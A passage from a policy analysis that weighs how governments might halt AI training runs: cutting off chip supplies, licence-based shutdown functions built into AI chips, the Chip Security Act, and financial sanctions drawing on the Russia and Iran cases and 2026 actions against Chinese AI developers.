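A government can stop new deliveries within days, but this is nearly useless for halting a current run, which can continue on the chips it already has. A cutoff is also hard to verify. Suppliers know what they have stopped shipping, but chips can change hands after import, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes checking who uses them inside China as structurally very difficult. The government can lift the cutoff with a signature, as the ZTE and H20 cases show, and deliveries can then resume if the target still wants them, though China's refusal of most H200s shows that it may not. Lifting the cutoff does not restore the target's lost time or undo its shift to domestic suppliers. Collateral harm, mostly from retaliation, ranges from lost sales for American chipmakers to idle car factories. The risk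 of escalation is high when the target is a Chinese company, because China has shown that it will restrict minerals and components on which other countries depend.

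## Shutdown functions built into AI chips

Cutting off a target's chip supply leaves it with the chips it already owns. Researchers have proposed AI chips that work only while an outside authority keeps renewing their permission to run. A developer would then depend on those renewals, much as ZTE depended on a steady supply of parts, and whoever issued them could stop a run on chips delivered years earlier. No AI chip on sale today is publicly known to work this way, but some of the underlying technology is already in use, and Congress may soon require chips abroad to be tracked.

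### The two proposals of 2024

Two reports developed the idea in early 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a security module for every high-performance AI chip made for data centres. The module would block the chip if its firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls it) was outdated or not genuine, or if the chip lacked a current operating licence where the rules required one. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, proposed a similar licence and a limit on how many chips could work together.

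Both reports were mainly about export controls. CNAS wanted a way to restrict chips that had reached a forbidden buyer, so the government could rely less on banning sales to whole countries. RAND presented the mechanisms as a possible reason to exempt some chips from the controls. The CNAS plan included enforcing limits on large training runs only as a later use, but an operating licence would also serve that purpose.

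### Four functions, and what each could do to a run

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account. It grew out of an August 2024 workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers, and it describes four functions.

An operating licence is a digital file that allows a chip to do a set amount of work. A meter on the chip counts the work, and when the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it gets another licence. The chip checks the licence itself, so it doesn't need a constant connection to the authority. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the licence could arrive on physical media, and they see licensing as a way to pause chips already in data centres.

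Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere verify facts about a chip, such as which firmware it is running or how much computation it has done. The chip signs a record of these facts with a secret key stored inside it, and the verifier uses a matching public key to confirm that the record came from that chip. A developer could in principle prove the size of a training run this way without revealing the model or the data. Attestation can't stop a run by itself, but CNAS suggests that an authority could withhold a licence from an owner who refused a legally required check.

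In a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a request and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies over fibre within two milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the area. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, estimates that the best accuracy is about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not neighbouring data centres. A location check could stop a run only if the chip also had a lock that disabled it in forbidden places.

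The remaining function limits how many chips can work together. In RAND's version, the manufacturer builds a fixed set of chips that communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. This could be awkward because chips in large clusters often break and need replacing. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap, which an authority could lower after the chips were installed. Lowering the cap would break up a large run but leave the chips free for smaller jobs, such as answering customers' questions, whereas an expired operating licence would stop both.

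### How a lapsed licence would end a run

The most detailed licensing design is in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), by James Petrie. It works like this:

1. When the chip starts up, it looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that a regulator has signed the licence, that the licence is for this chip, and that it is unused.
3. It adds the licence's allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that time a processor's operations) to its meter and begins work.
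4. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use about a thousand trillion cycles in a week, so a weekly licence would allow roughly that many. If the authority stopped issuing licences, the chips would halt as their allowances ran out, with no need for a shutdown command.

The length of the licence therefore determines how quickly the halt takes effect. Petrie would ideally let chips store several licences, so that a late delivery didn't interrupt work. If each licence lasts for time *L* and every chip holds *k* sp

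are ones, the chips keep working for between *kL* and (*k* + 1)*L* after the authority stops issuing licences. That is one to two weeks with weekly licences and one spare, or at most a day with daily licences and no spares.

However, short licences make it more likely that other users' chips will stop by accident. An authority that renewed licences daily for 100,000 chips would have to issue 36.5 million licences a year. If its system failed for a day and the chips had no spare licences, all of them could stand idle, at a cost of up to $4.8 million in the earlier illustration. The authority would need a very dependable way to issue licences if it wanted both a fast halt and reliable service.

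A run might stop before most of its chips' licences expired, because losing a single chip can force the whole job to restart. If the designers made unlicensed chips slow down rather than stop, the run would be delayed but not halted.

To restore the run, the authority would issue new licences and the developer would load the latest checkpoint, which the lapse would not damage because it is in ordinary storage. At Reflection a typical restart took about an hour, and a restart after a short lapse might not take much longer. A developer that knew when its licences would expire could save a checkpoint just beforehand and lose almost no work. If it owned the chips, it would still have them, whereas a suspended cloud customer could lose its chips to someone else.

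A chip's response to tampering could be much harder to reverse. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), published on AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's website, calls for a device that would stop working permanently if someone physically tampered with it. O'Gara and colleagues list responses ranging from deleting a key that the chip needs to boot to destroying the chip. They warn that even rare false alarms could disrupt a large cluster. For example, if each chip had one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 27 a day. Most owners would refuse such chips if each alarm destroyed one.

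### Readiness, time and cost

CNAS estimated that leading firms could develop adequately secure hardware in 18 months to four years, and that such chips would take roughly another four years to become widespread. Nearly three years after that estimate, no leading firm has announced an AI chip with an operating licence, so development may have barely started.

Barnett and colleagues grade hardware-enabled mechanisms low in technological readiness, which means that such a mechanism "lacks even functional prototypes" and that important parts of it are still undefined. CNAS is more optimistic, partly because it takes into account the components, many of which are already in commercial chips. But it also acknowledges that designers of commercial chips don't usually expect a well-resourced opponent to have physical possession of the hardware. A government trying to halt a rival's run would face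 such an opponent, so the low grade is fair for this use.

Barnett and colleagues give high grades to inspections and to monitoring or restricting chips at the data-centre level. A government with access to a data centre therefore has simpler ways to halt a run than shutdown functions. These functions would be most useful where inspectors can't go, but they would also need the strongest protection there.

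The extra silicon should be cheap. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each chip. Each block would check separately for permission and stop essential operations without it. A block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or under half a percent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. O'Gara and colleagues give no price, but think it plausible that shutdown functions would not add a large percentage to the cost of an already expensive chip. Research, testing and disruption to data centres would probably cost more than the transistors.

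### What chips can do today

Some products already perform part of each function:

| Function | Nearest product so far | Could it halt a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating licence | Intel On Demand, which charged customers to unlock features of server processors | No |
| Remote attestation | Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips | No, it only reports |
| Location check | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software | No, it only reports |
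| Limit on linking chips | Encryption hardware in the H100, which could be one component | No |

Fleet Intelligence is the most important of these for policy. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves to monitor their chips. The company stressed that the software could read data but not change how a chip operated. Nvidia has since released it for free. It can confirm daily that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, but only on the two newest generations, which exclude the older H100 and H200.

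On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitored more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, but a tool that was optional in 2025 will become compulsory for some customers. Critics of built-in controls could reasonably worry that a shutdown function would spread in the same way.

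### Why chips already sold are mostly out of reach

Designers have to build a hardware shutdown function into a chip before it is manufactured. The million or so restricted Nvidia chips that may already be in China have no known shutdown function, and nobody can add new circuits to them.

Firmware is more flexible because it could add a shutdown function to some existing chips. Petrie's design relies on security hardware that some chips already have, and CNAS suggested adding an early form of licence to exported chips through an update. But the owner would have to install the update. An American cloud company might do so if the law required it, but a Chinese developer that expected the United States to switch off its chips would have good reason to refuse.

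O'Gara and colleagues warn that the number of AI chips without a shutdown function keeps growing. These chips would matter less over time if a rule required the function in all new ones, because AI chips last only about three years (an assumption by O'Gara and colleagues) and newer ones are more powerful. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, chips made before the rule took effect would supply at most a tenth of all AI compute two years later.

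That tenth would still equal all the world's compute when the rule began, enough to train any model that existed then. Better training methods would let developers do more with it. Manufacturers could also keep making chips without the function. CNAS argued in 2024 that only a few allied countries would need to cooperate, because they controlled the supply of the most advanced chips. But Huawei now designs AI chips that Chinese factories can make, and those chips would include the function only if China agreed.

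### An off-switch that rivals hold jointly

China is unlikely to accept chips that only the United States can turn off, so one option is for both countries to control the licences. Petrie's design lets more than one regulator sign a licence, and O'Gara and colleagues list joint licensing as a subject for research. Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* that such chips would have their most distinctive advantages in international governance, because a processor on each chip could be used to make verifiable claims about its past and future behaviour.

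If every large AI chip in both countries needed a licence signed by both governments, either government could halt large training runs everywhere by refusing to sign. Refusing would also halt its own runs, which is a good reason not to do it lightly, although the country behind in AI would have less to lose. If one signature were enough, neither government could stop the other's runs, so a halt would need both to agree.

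With more countries, the rule could require signatures from *k* out of *n* governments, so *n* − *k* + 1 refusals would cause a halt. If four out of five had to sign, two refusals would be enough. A higher *k* makes a halt easier to trigger but also easier for a few governments to abuse. Engineering can't remove that trade-off, so the countries would have to negotiate the value of *k*.

Tim Fist of CNAS compares chip mechanisms to the seismometers that detect underground nuclear tests, without which some test-ban treaties would have been impossible. The comparison fits attestation, which also lets countries check on one another. A joint off-switch would go much further than a seismometer, which can't stop a test. Each country would also need to be sure that the other's chips contained the mechanism, and Barnett and colleagues give a low readiness grade to checking that as well. There is no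 public sign that either government is considering a joint switch.

### China's summons and Nvidia's answer

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced American chips sold abroad. Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored a House version. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) notes that the bill also called for assessing mechanisms to stop unauthorised use, which many people took to mean a kill switch.

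At the end of July, about two weeks after the United States let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 to China, China's internet regulator summoned the company. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the regulator demanded documents about an alleged backdoor, a hidden means of access, that could shut down the H20 remotely. The regulator also pointed to American lawmakers' demands for tracking functions. It has published no technical evidence that the H20 has such a backdoor.

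Nvidia denied the allegation. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also argued that the company's chips should never have a kill switch, which would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

Nvidia's main historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. The chip encrypted phone calls, but the government held keys that let it listen in. Researchers found serious flaws in the system, and few customers wanted a chip the government could get into. Nvidia concluded that a built-in backdoor creates a single point of failure and destroys users' trust.

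The comparison with the Clipper chip is only partly fair. The Clipper chip would have given the government access to private conversations, but an operating licence need not reveal anything about the work a chip is doing. In its proposal, CNAS also rejects secret monitoring and insecure backdoors. In a later piece, CNAS (2024) contrasted the Clipper chip with Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks that blocks unauthorised software and helps deter theft. Apple's module shows that a built-in control can be popular, but it mainly protects the device's owner. A shutdown function would restrict the owner, so gaining trust would be harder.

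Nvidia's argument about a single point of failure is stronger. O'Gara and colleagues agree that centralised control over chips would attract malicious actors, who might use it to disrupt legitimate work. CNAS's remedies include introducing the mechanisms in stages and offering prizes for finding security flaws. These would reduce the risk, but a fault in a system that licensed most of the world's AI chips could still do enormous damage.

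### The Chip Security Act in late 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over alleged chip smuggling (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July, senators planned to add it to the defence bill that Congress passes every year.

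The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, recalled that Nvidia's representatives privately said "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence two weeks later makes Foster's account easier to believe.

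On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach the bill to the defence package. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the bill would require the Commerce Department to make companies either track where their advanced chips go after export or keep checks on their stock. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the package.

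The Act would not require a shutdown function. Depending on the rules, a company might comply through inspections, written statements or signals from the chip. The Senate's original text could have led to stronger requirements, but not quickly. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, it required location checks within 180 days and a study of other security methods within a year. The department could then have required some of those methods within two more years, so even under that text, an American rule on stronger chip controls would have been about three years away.

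### Tractors in Chechnya and chipmaking machines in Taiwan

Manufacturers of other equipment can already disable it from a distance. In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had stolen almost $5 million of farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine. They took some of it more than 700 miles to Chechnya, but couldn't start the harvesters because someone had locked them remotely. The report relied on an unnamed Ukrainian businessman.

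If his account is accurate, a remote lock disabled the machines without destroying them, even after they had entered hostile territory. The thieves apparently didn't expect it, but a state that bought thousands of AI chips for its most important project would consider that possibility beforehand. We can therefore learn little from the harvester lock about how well one on an AI chip would hold up.

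In May 2024, Bloomberg reported a case involving much more valuable equipment. According to people familiar with the matter, the Dutch company ASML and its customer TSMC could disable the most advanced chipmaking machines in Taiwan if China invaded. ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could do so remotely. Some of these machines cost more than €200 million each. They also need frequent maintenance from ASML, so an invader would have trouble running them for long even if nobody disabled them.

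Nobody has publicly used that function, so there is no evidence of how well it works. But TSMC kept buying the machines, perhaps because it had no other supplier and shared the aim of keeping them out of an invader's hands. A Chinese AI developer might also buy chips with an off-switch if it had no alternative, but it would not share the aim behind the switch.

### Government abuse and lost sales

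A government with a shutdown function could use it for political or commercial reasons. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge this danger and propose covering only the chips that pose the most risk. High-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a narrow rule would leave nearly all other electronics unaffected. Such a rule also weakens one of Nvidia's warnings, which is that medical scanners, air-traffic systems and game consoles use its chips. The licensing proposals mainly cover data-centre chips.

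But a narrow rule would not protect the owners of those chips. The June 2026 order against Anthropic depended on the company complying, and it could have defied the order and argued its case in court. Chips with expired licences would stop working, even if a judge later found the refusal to renew them unlawful. A fair system would need a quick appeal and a clear rule for when the authority must renew a licence. None of the technical designs can provide these, and the American government did not offer them in June.

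The disagreement over whether tracking would hurt sales is harder to settle. Many companies fear that foreign customers will avoid tracked chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, argues that location checks would increase exports. Without them, it says, the government must either impose broad restrictions that push customers towards Chinese chips or approve sales that lead to massive smuggling. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the new rules of November 2026 were "another hurdle" for honest customers, but that his company would gladly use Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get chips.

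Rudometkin's reaction suggests that location checks could help sales where the alternative is no licence at all. But an unproven allegation of a shutdown function helped turn Beijing against the H20, and a real one would give foreign buyers a much stronger reason to buy from other suppliers.

### Judged on the five tests

AI chips on sale today have no publicly known shutdown function, so this method cannot yet halt a run. If future chips had one, a halt could take a day or several weeks, depending on how long the licences lasted. A halt could be easier to verify than with any cutoff of supplies, since each chip could prove its own status, but chips without the function would not be covered. A lapsed licence is easy to reverse because a new one restores the chip and the checkpoint survives, but a response to tampering might destroy the chip. Collateral harm could be large if the same chips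 served customers, though a cap on linking chips would reduce it. The risk of escalation is high if one country can switch off another's chips, as China's reaction to a mere allegation of this suggests, and would probably be lower if both had agreed to share control of the switch.

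## Financial sanctions: Russia, Iran and the general record

Financial sanctions are less direct than withholding a chip's operating licences, which could stop the chip itself. Sanctions make it hard for the developer to pay for what a run needs. Governments have used them against one another for more than a century, so there is a lot of evidence on how well they work, but most of it concerns effects over years, and a training run lasts weeks or months.

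### Freezes, payment systems and third parties

An asset freeze bars everyone under the sanctioning government's jurisdiction from dealing with the target's property. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces these freezes. An American company generally can't sell anything to a blocked firm, pay it or take its money. The same applies to any company at least half owned by blocked parties. The target still owns its property and can use it again if the government lifts the freeze.

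A government can also cut the target's banks off from payment systems. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, carries payment instructions between more than 11,000 financial institutions. It doesn't hold or move money, so a disconnected bank can still make payments by slower means. Losing access to American banks is usually worse, because most dollar payments between foreign companies pass through them.

Penalties on third parties, often called secondary sanctions, put a foreign bank or supplier at risk of having its own assets frozen if it helps the target. The U.S. Treasury, for example, blocked Mustad Limited, a Hong Kong company, for helping Iran's Revolutionary Guards pay for weapons. Most banks would rather lose one customer than access to dollars, so the threat alone is often enough.

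### How sanctions could reach a training run

No government is publicly known to have sanctioned a developer during a large training run, so the times below are estimates based on other cases.

| What the developer pays for | How sanctions could interfere | Time to affect a run already under way |
|---|---|---|
| Rented compute | The provider suspends service to avoid penalties | Days |
| New chips | Suppliers refuse to sell and banks refuse the payments | None for the current run, months for the next |
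| Electricity | The utility or its bank fears penalties | Days to weeks abroad, probably never at home |
| Salaries | Foreign staff leave, or the developer can't pay them | Weeks to months |
| Investment | Foreign investors withdraw and new funding fails | Months, until the cash runs out |

The approach in the first row is the most promising for a quick halt. Microsoft suspended its service to Nayara Energy within ten days of the European sanctions, although nobody had ordered it to cut off that service.

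A developer that owns its chips is much harder to reach with financial sanctions. If it has 100,000 chips that each need 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, and it pays 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $8 million a month. Renting the same chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $146 million a month. A Chinese developer could pay for the electricity in yuan, from a Chinese bank to a Chinese utility, without involving any American company. A reserve of $100 million would cover a year of electricity. The developer would also have to pay salaries, but it could pay most of them in yuan too.

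Sanctions are also the wrong tool for a government to use against developers in its own country. The main American sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, deals with threats that come wholly or largely from abroad, so Washington would have to stop an American company's run in some other way.

### How often sanctions succeed

The best-known study is by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. They gave each sanctions episode since the First World War two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what the sanctioning government wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two and counted 9 or more as a success, so an episode needed at least a 3 on both. A partial concession could count as a success. In *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, Hufbauer counts a third of 224 episodes as successes and admits to applying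 "tolerant standards."

In the study's 2007 edition, sanctions succeeded in 51% of cases where the sanctioning government wanted a modest policy change, such as the release of a prisoner, and in about 30% where it wanted a major policy change or a weaker foreign military. Giving up a leading AI project would surely be a major change for any state that had backed one.

The political scientist Robert Pape rechecked the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*. He attributed 18 of the others to direct or indirect force. In eight, the target never made the concessions, and six were trade disputes, which Pape considered a separate subject. The remaining three were too unclear to count. By his count, the success rate is about 4%.

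Elliott replied that Pape's standard for success was too strict, since governments often combine sanctions with force and a sanction can contribute to a result without causing it alone. Pape defended his lower count in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Pape's count is the better guide to whether sanctions alone could stop a run, and Hufbauer's is more useful to a government that also plans to cut off chips and cloud services.

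### The cases that never reach the record

Both counts have a selection problem. A target that sanctions would hurt badly, and that doesn't care much about the issue, will often give in to the threat alone. The government then doesn't need to impose sanctions, so a study of imposed sanctions leaves the case out. The cases it includes are mostly targets that expected sanctions and decided to resist.

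Suppose a government threatens sanctions in 100 disputes. In 40 of them, the target concedes at once. The government imposes sanctions in the other 60, and 20 of those targets eventually concede. A study of only the imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 33%, although the government got its way in 60% of the disputes.

*Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a dataset that records threats of sanctions as well as sanctions that governments carried out. *Sanction threats* (Morgan, 2025) concludes that sanctions look much more useful when threats are included. The New York Times (2022) reported that the Global Sanctions Database, which covers imposed sanctions, shows governments fully achieving 35% of their aims. Two of the database's researchers cautioned that judging aims and results always involves some subjectivity.

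*Success of Economic Sanctions Threats* examines which threats work, using Morgan's data on expected costs and measures of how well the two governments know each other and how democratic they are. Threats worked much better when the sanctions would cost the target more. They also did better relative to imposed sanctions when there was less uncertainty and when leaders would suffer more politically at home for backing down.

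But counting threats can bias the results in the other direction. Governments may prefer to threaten when they expect to win, and a target that concedes after a threat might have been about to concede anyway. The higher success rates are therefore probably slight overestimates.

For AI, these findings suggest that a threat of sanctions would work best on a commercial developer that depends on American cloud services, investors or customers, and might work within days. A developer is much more likely to resist if its government believes the model will decide the country's place in the world. A threat also gives such a developer time to move its money, buy spare parts and copy its checkpoints.

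### Russia since 2022

Russia shows how quickly sanctions can cause a financial shock and how well a large state can absorb one. Within days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, nearly half the total. The EU also ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks within ten days. The EU initially spared Sberbank, the country's largest bank, and Gazprombank because European countries used them to pay for energy.

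The rouble lost more than a third of its value in about two weeks, even though the central bank raised its interest rate to 20% four days after the invasion. But the bank also restricted transfers abroad, oil and gas money kept coming in, and by the end of April the rouble had returned to its pre-war level. The International Monetary Fund forecast that month that the economy would shrink by 8.5% in 2022. It shrank by less than 2% and grew the following year, and Russia kept fighting throughout.

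The same coalition restricted exports of chips and other technology to Russia. Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics and their colleagues calculated that Russia imported $8.8 billion of goods useful on the battlefield in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% less than before the full-scale sanctions. Many of these goods came through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Bloomberg reported that Russia imported more than $1 billion worth of chips from American and European companies in the first nine months of that year.

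Most of those were ordinary chips, but some AI hardware got through too. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia between April and August, for about $300 million. Each server can hold eight AI chips such as the H100, and the price of about $270,000 per server suggests that most held all eight. If every server did, the shipments included nearly 8,900 chips, more than half the number Meta used to train Llama 3.

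The controls did make such goods more expensive. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that the average price of controlled goods from China rose by 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for buyers elsewhere. Such an increase is a serious burden for an army that uses up components every day, but a well-funded AI developer could pay nearly double for its chips once and then train on them for years.

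Threatening third parties worked better, at least for a while. In December 2023 President Biden authorised penalties on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's defence industry. Chinese banks became much more cautious, and in March 2024 Chinese exports to Russia were 16% lower than a year earlier. But traders found smaller banks and new intermediaries, and exports for all of 2024 grew by 4%.

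Russia retaliated against foreign companies that still had property there. In July 2023 it took control of the Russian subsidiaries of the French food company Danone and the Danish brewer Carlsberg.

A freeze can also become harder to lift over time, as happened with Russia's reserves. Until December 2025 the EU had to renew its freeze every six months by unanimous vote, so a single member state could have ended it. To prevent this, the EU made the freeze on about €210 billion indefinite. The money still belongs to Russia, but by then European governments were treating it as security for the cost of rebuilding Ukraine, which shows how a freeze meant to stop one thing can easily become leverage for another.

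### Iran and the slow return of business

Iran is a better test of reversibility because governments have lifted sanctions on it and then reimposed them. In March 2012 SWIFT disconnected about 30 Iranian banks under European law. In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. CNAS's *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019) calls this a success for financial sanctions, which seems fair, though the agreement came more than three years after the SWIFT cutoff.

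The sanctions relief took effect on 16 January 2016, after inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the required steps. Some of it worked quickly. SWIFT reconnected most of the banks within weeks, and Iran's oil exports roughly doubled within a year.

Large Western banks mostly stayed away from Iran. The United States had lifted many of its penalties on foreign companies, but American banks still couldn't handle Iranian business, so almost any payment in dollars remained dangerous. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay $8.9 billion for breaking American sanctions on Iran, Sudan and Cuba. In May 2016 Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers in London to assure them that legitimate business with Iran was allowed. Stuart Levey, the chief legal officer of HSBC and a former head of sanctions at the US Treasury, responded in the Wall Street Journal that HSBC had no intention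 of doing new business involving Iran.

Other companies came back slowly. Airbus needed American licences because its aircraft contain American parts. It signed a contract to sell Iran Air 100 planes in December 2016, 11 months after the relief, and had delivered three when the sanctions returned. The French oil company Total took until July 2017 to sign a contract to develop a large gas field.

President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and gave companies 90 or 180 days to end their business in Iran. The EU made it illegal for European companies to comply with the renewed American sanctions, but Total left Iran anyway because it could not risk losing access to American banks and investors. Several European governments set up a company, INSTEX, to trade with Iran without dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023. Iran began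 exceeding the agreed nuclear limits in 2019.

The United Nations measures came back through the "snapback" clause in the 2015 agreement, which allowed any participant to restore them without facing a veto. Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025, and the measures returned 30 days later. Russia and China rejected the restoration as legally void. Restoring a sanction, like lifting one, therefore has little effect until other people change their behaviour.

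Snapback let governments reimpose sanctions if Iran cheated, which made relief safer to grant but less valuable to Iran, because companies knew that a new contract might become illegal within months. An agreement to lift sanctions on an AI developer would face the same problem. The developer could load its checkpoint on the day the sanctions ended, but banks, chip suppliers and cloud providers might wait a year or more to see whether the relief would last.

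### Sanctions on AI developers

Proposals to sanction AI developers became common in 2026, mostly in response to distillation (training one model on another's answers). In February Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity.

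In April, Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. It would have the government identify foreign entities that copy American models in this way and consider using the Commerce Department's trade blacklist or the 1977 emergency powers against them. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a draft. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 a week after its introduction, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supports the bill's aim but wants changes to avoid discouraging legitimate research.

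The most detailed plan is in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, and it has three phases:

1. The Commerce Department puts the three developers on its Entity List, as it did with Huawei.
2. The President declares an emergency, bans American cloud companies from providing them with training compute, and freezes the assets of individuals and intermediaries involved in the copying.
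3. If the developers don't change their behaviour, the President freezes their own assets and threatens foreign cloud providers and chip traders that help them.

The second phase comes closest to a halt, because it could stop any run on rented American chips. The third could extend that to rented chips in other countries. Neither would directly stop a run on chips that a developer owns in China. According to the plan, listed Chinese technology companies have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks, which is why it calls for the automatic extension to majority-owned companies.

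The plan pairs each phase with conditions for easing the pressure, such as verifiable commitments to stop the copying. This is sensible because a target that expects sanctions to continue whatever it does has little reason to comply. Such conditions would be harder to write for a dangerous training run, because a company can detect fraudulent accounts on its own service but can't easily see whether a competitor in another country has stopped training.

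Washington has been cautious so far. Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026) reports that by June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese model makers with sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). In mid-October, Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that the government had still not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

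The State Department sanctioned Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, a small AI company, on 19 October. Linwei Ding had founded it while working as an engineer at Google, and a jury convicted Ding in January of stealing Google's AI trade secrets. The department also sanctioned MiraclePlus, a start-up investor that had given Zhisuan seed capital, and three related entities. It used a 2022 law on trade-secret theft that it had first applied in February, to a Russian broker and two companies, as King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) explains.

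OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) shows that a government can impose many financial sanctions at once. The sanctions on the MiraclePlus funds freeze their property, block foreign-exchange deals and bank transfers under American jurisdiction, cap loans from American banks at $10 million a year, and stop Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or debt. Investors and business partners have until 19 January 2027 to wind down their dealings with MiraclePlus, but this exemption doesn't cover Zhisuan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

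This is a weak precedent for halting a run. The sanctions came more than two years after prosecutors charged Ding in 2024, and the three-month wind-down period is longer than many training runs. There is no public sign that Zhisuan was training a large model. The law also requires a finding about stolen trade secrets, so a run that was merely dangerous wouldn't qualify. The action against the investor is the most useful part of the precedent because it gives other investors a reason to check what a start-up is doing before they fund it, which could prevent some future runs.

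China's commerce ministry promised unspecified "necessary measures" in response, ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported. China had reacted more strongly in June, after the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to a list of "Chinese military companies." That list doesn't freeze assets, but two weeks later China restricted 56 American entities, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) names two rare-earth producers, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, among those barred from receiving Chinese goods with military uses. A full asset freeze on one of China's leading AI developers would probably provoke a more severe response.

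The two governments have a channel for discussing such disputes, the China-US AI dialogue. When the ministry objected to the October sanctions and to a separate American ban on Chinese AI products in civilian agencies, it urged Washington to make good use of the dialogue, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

### Judged on the five tests

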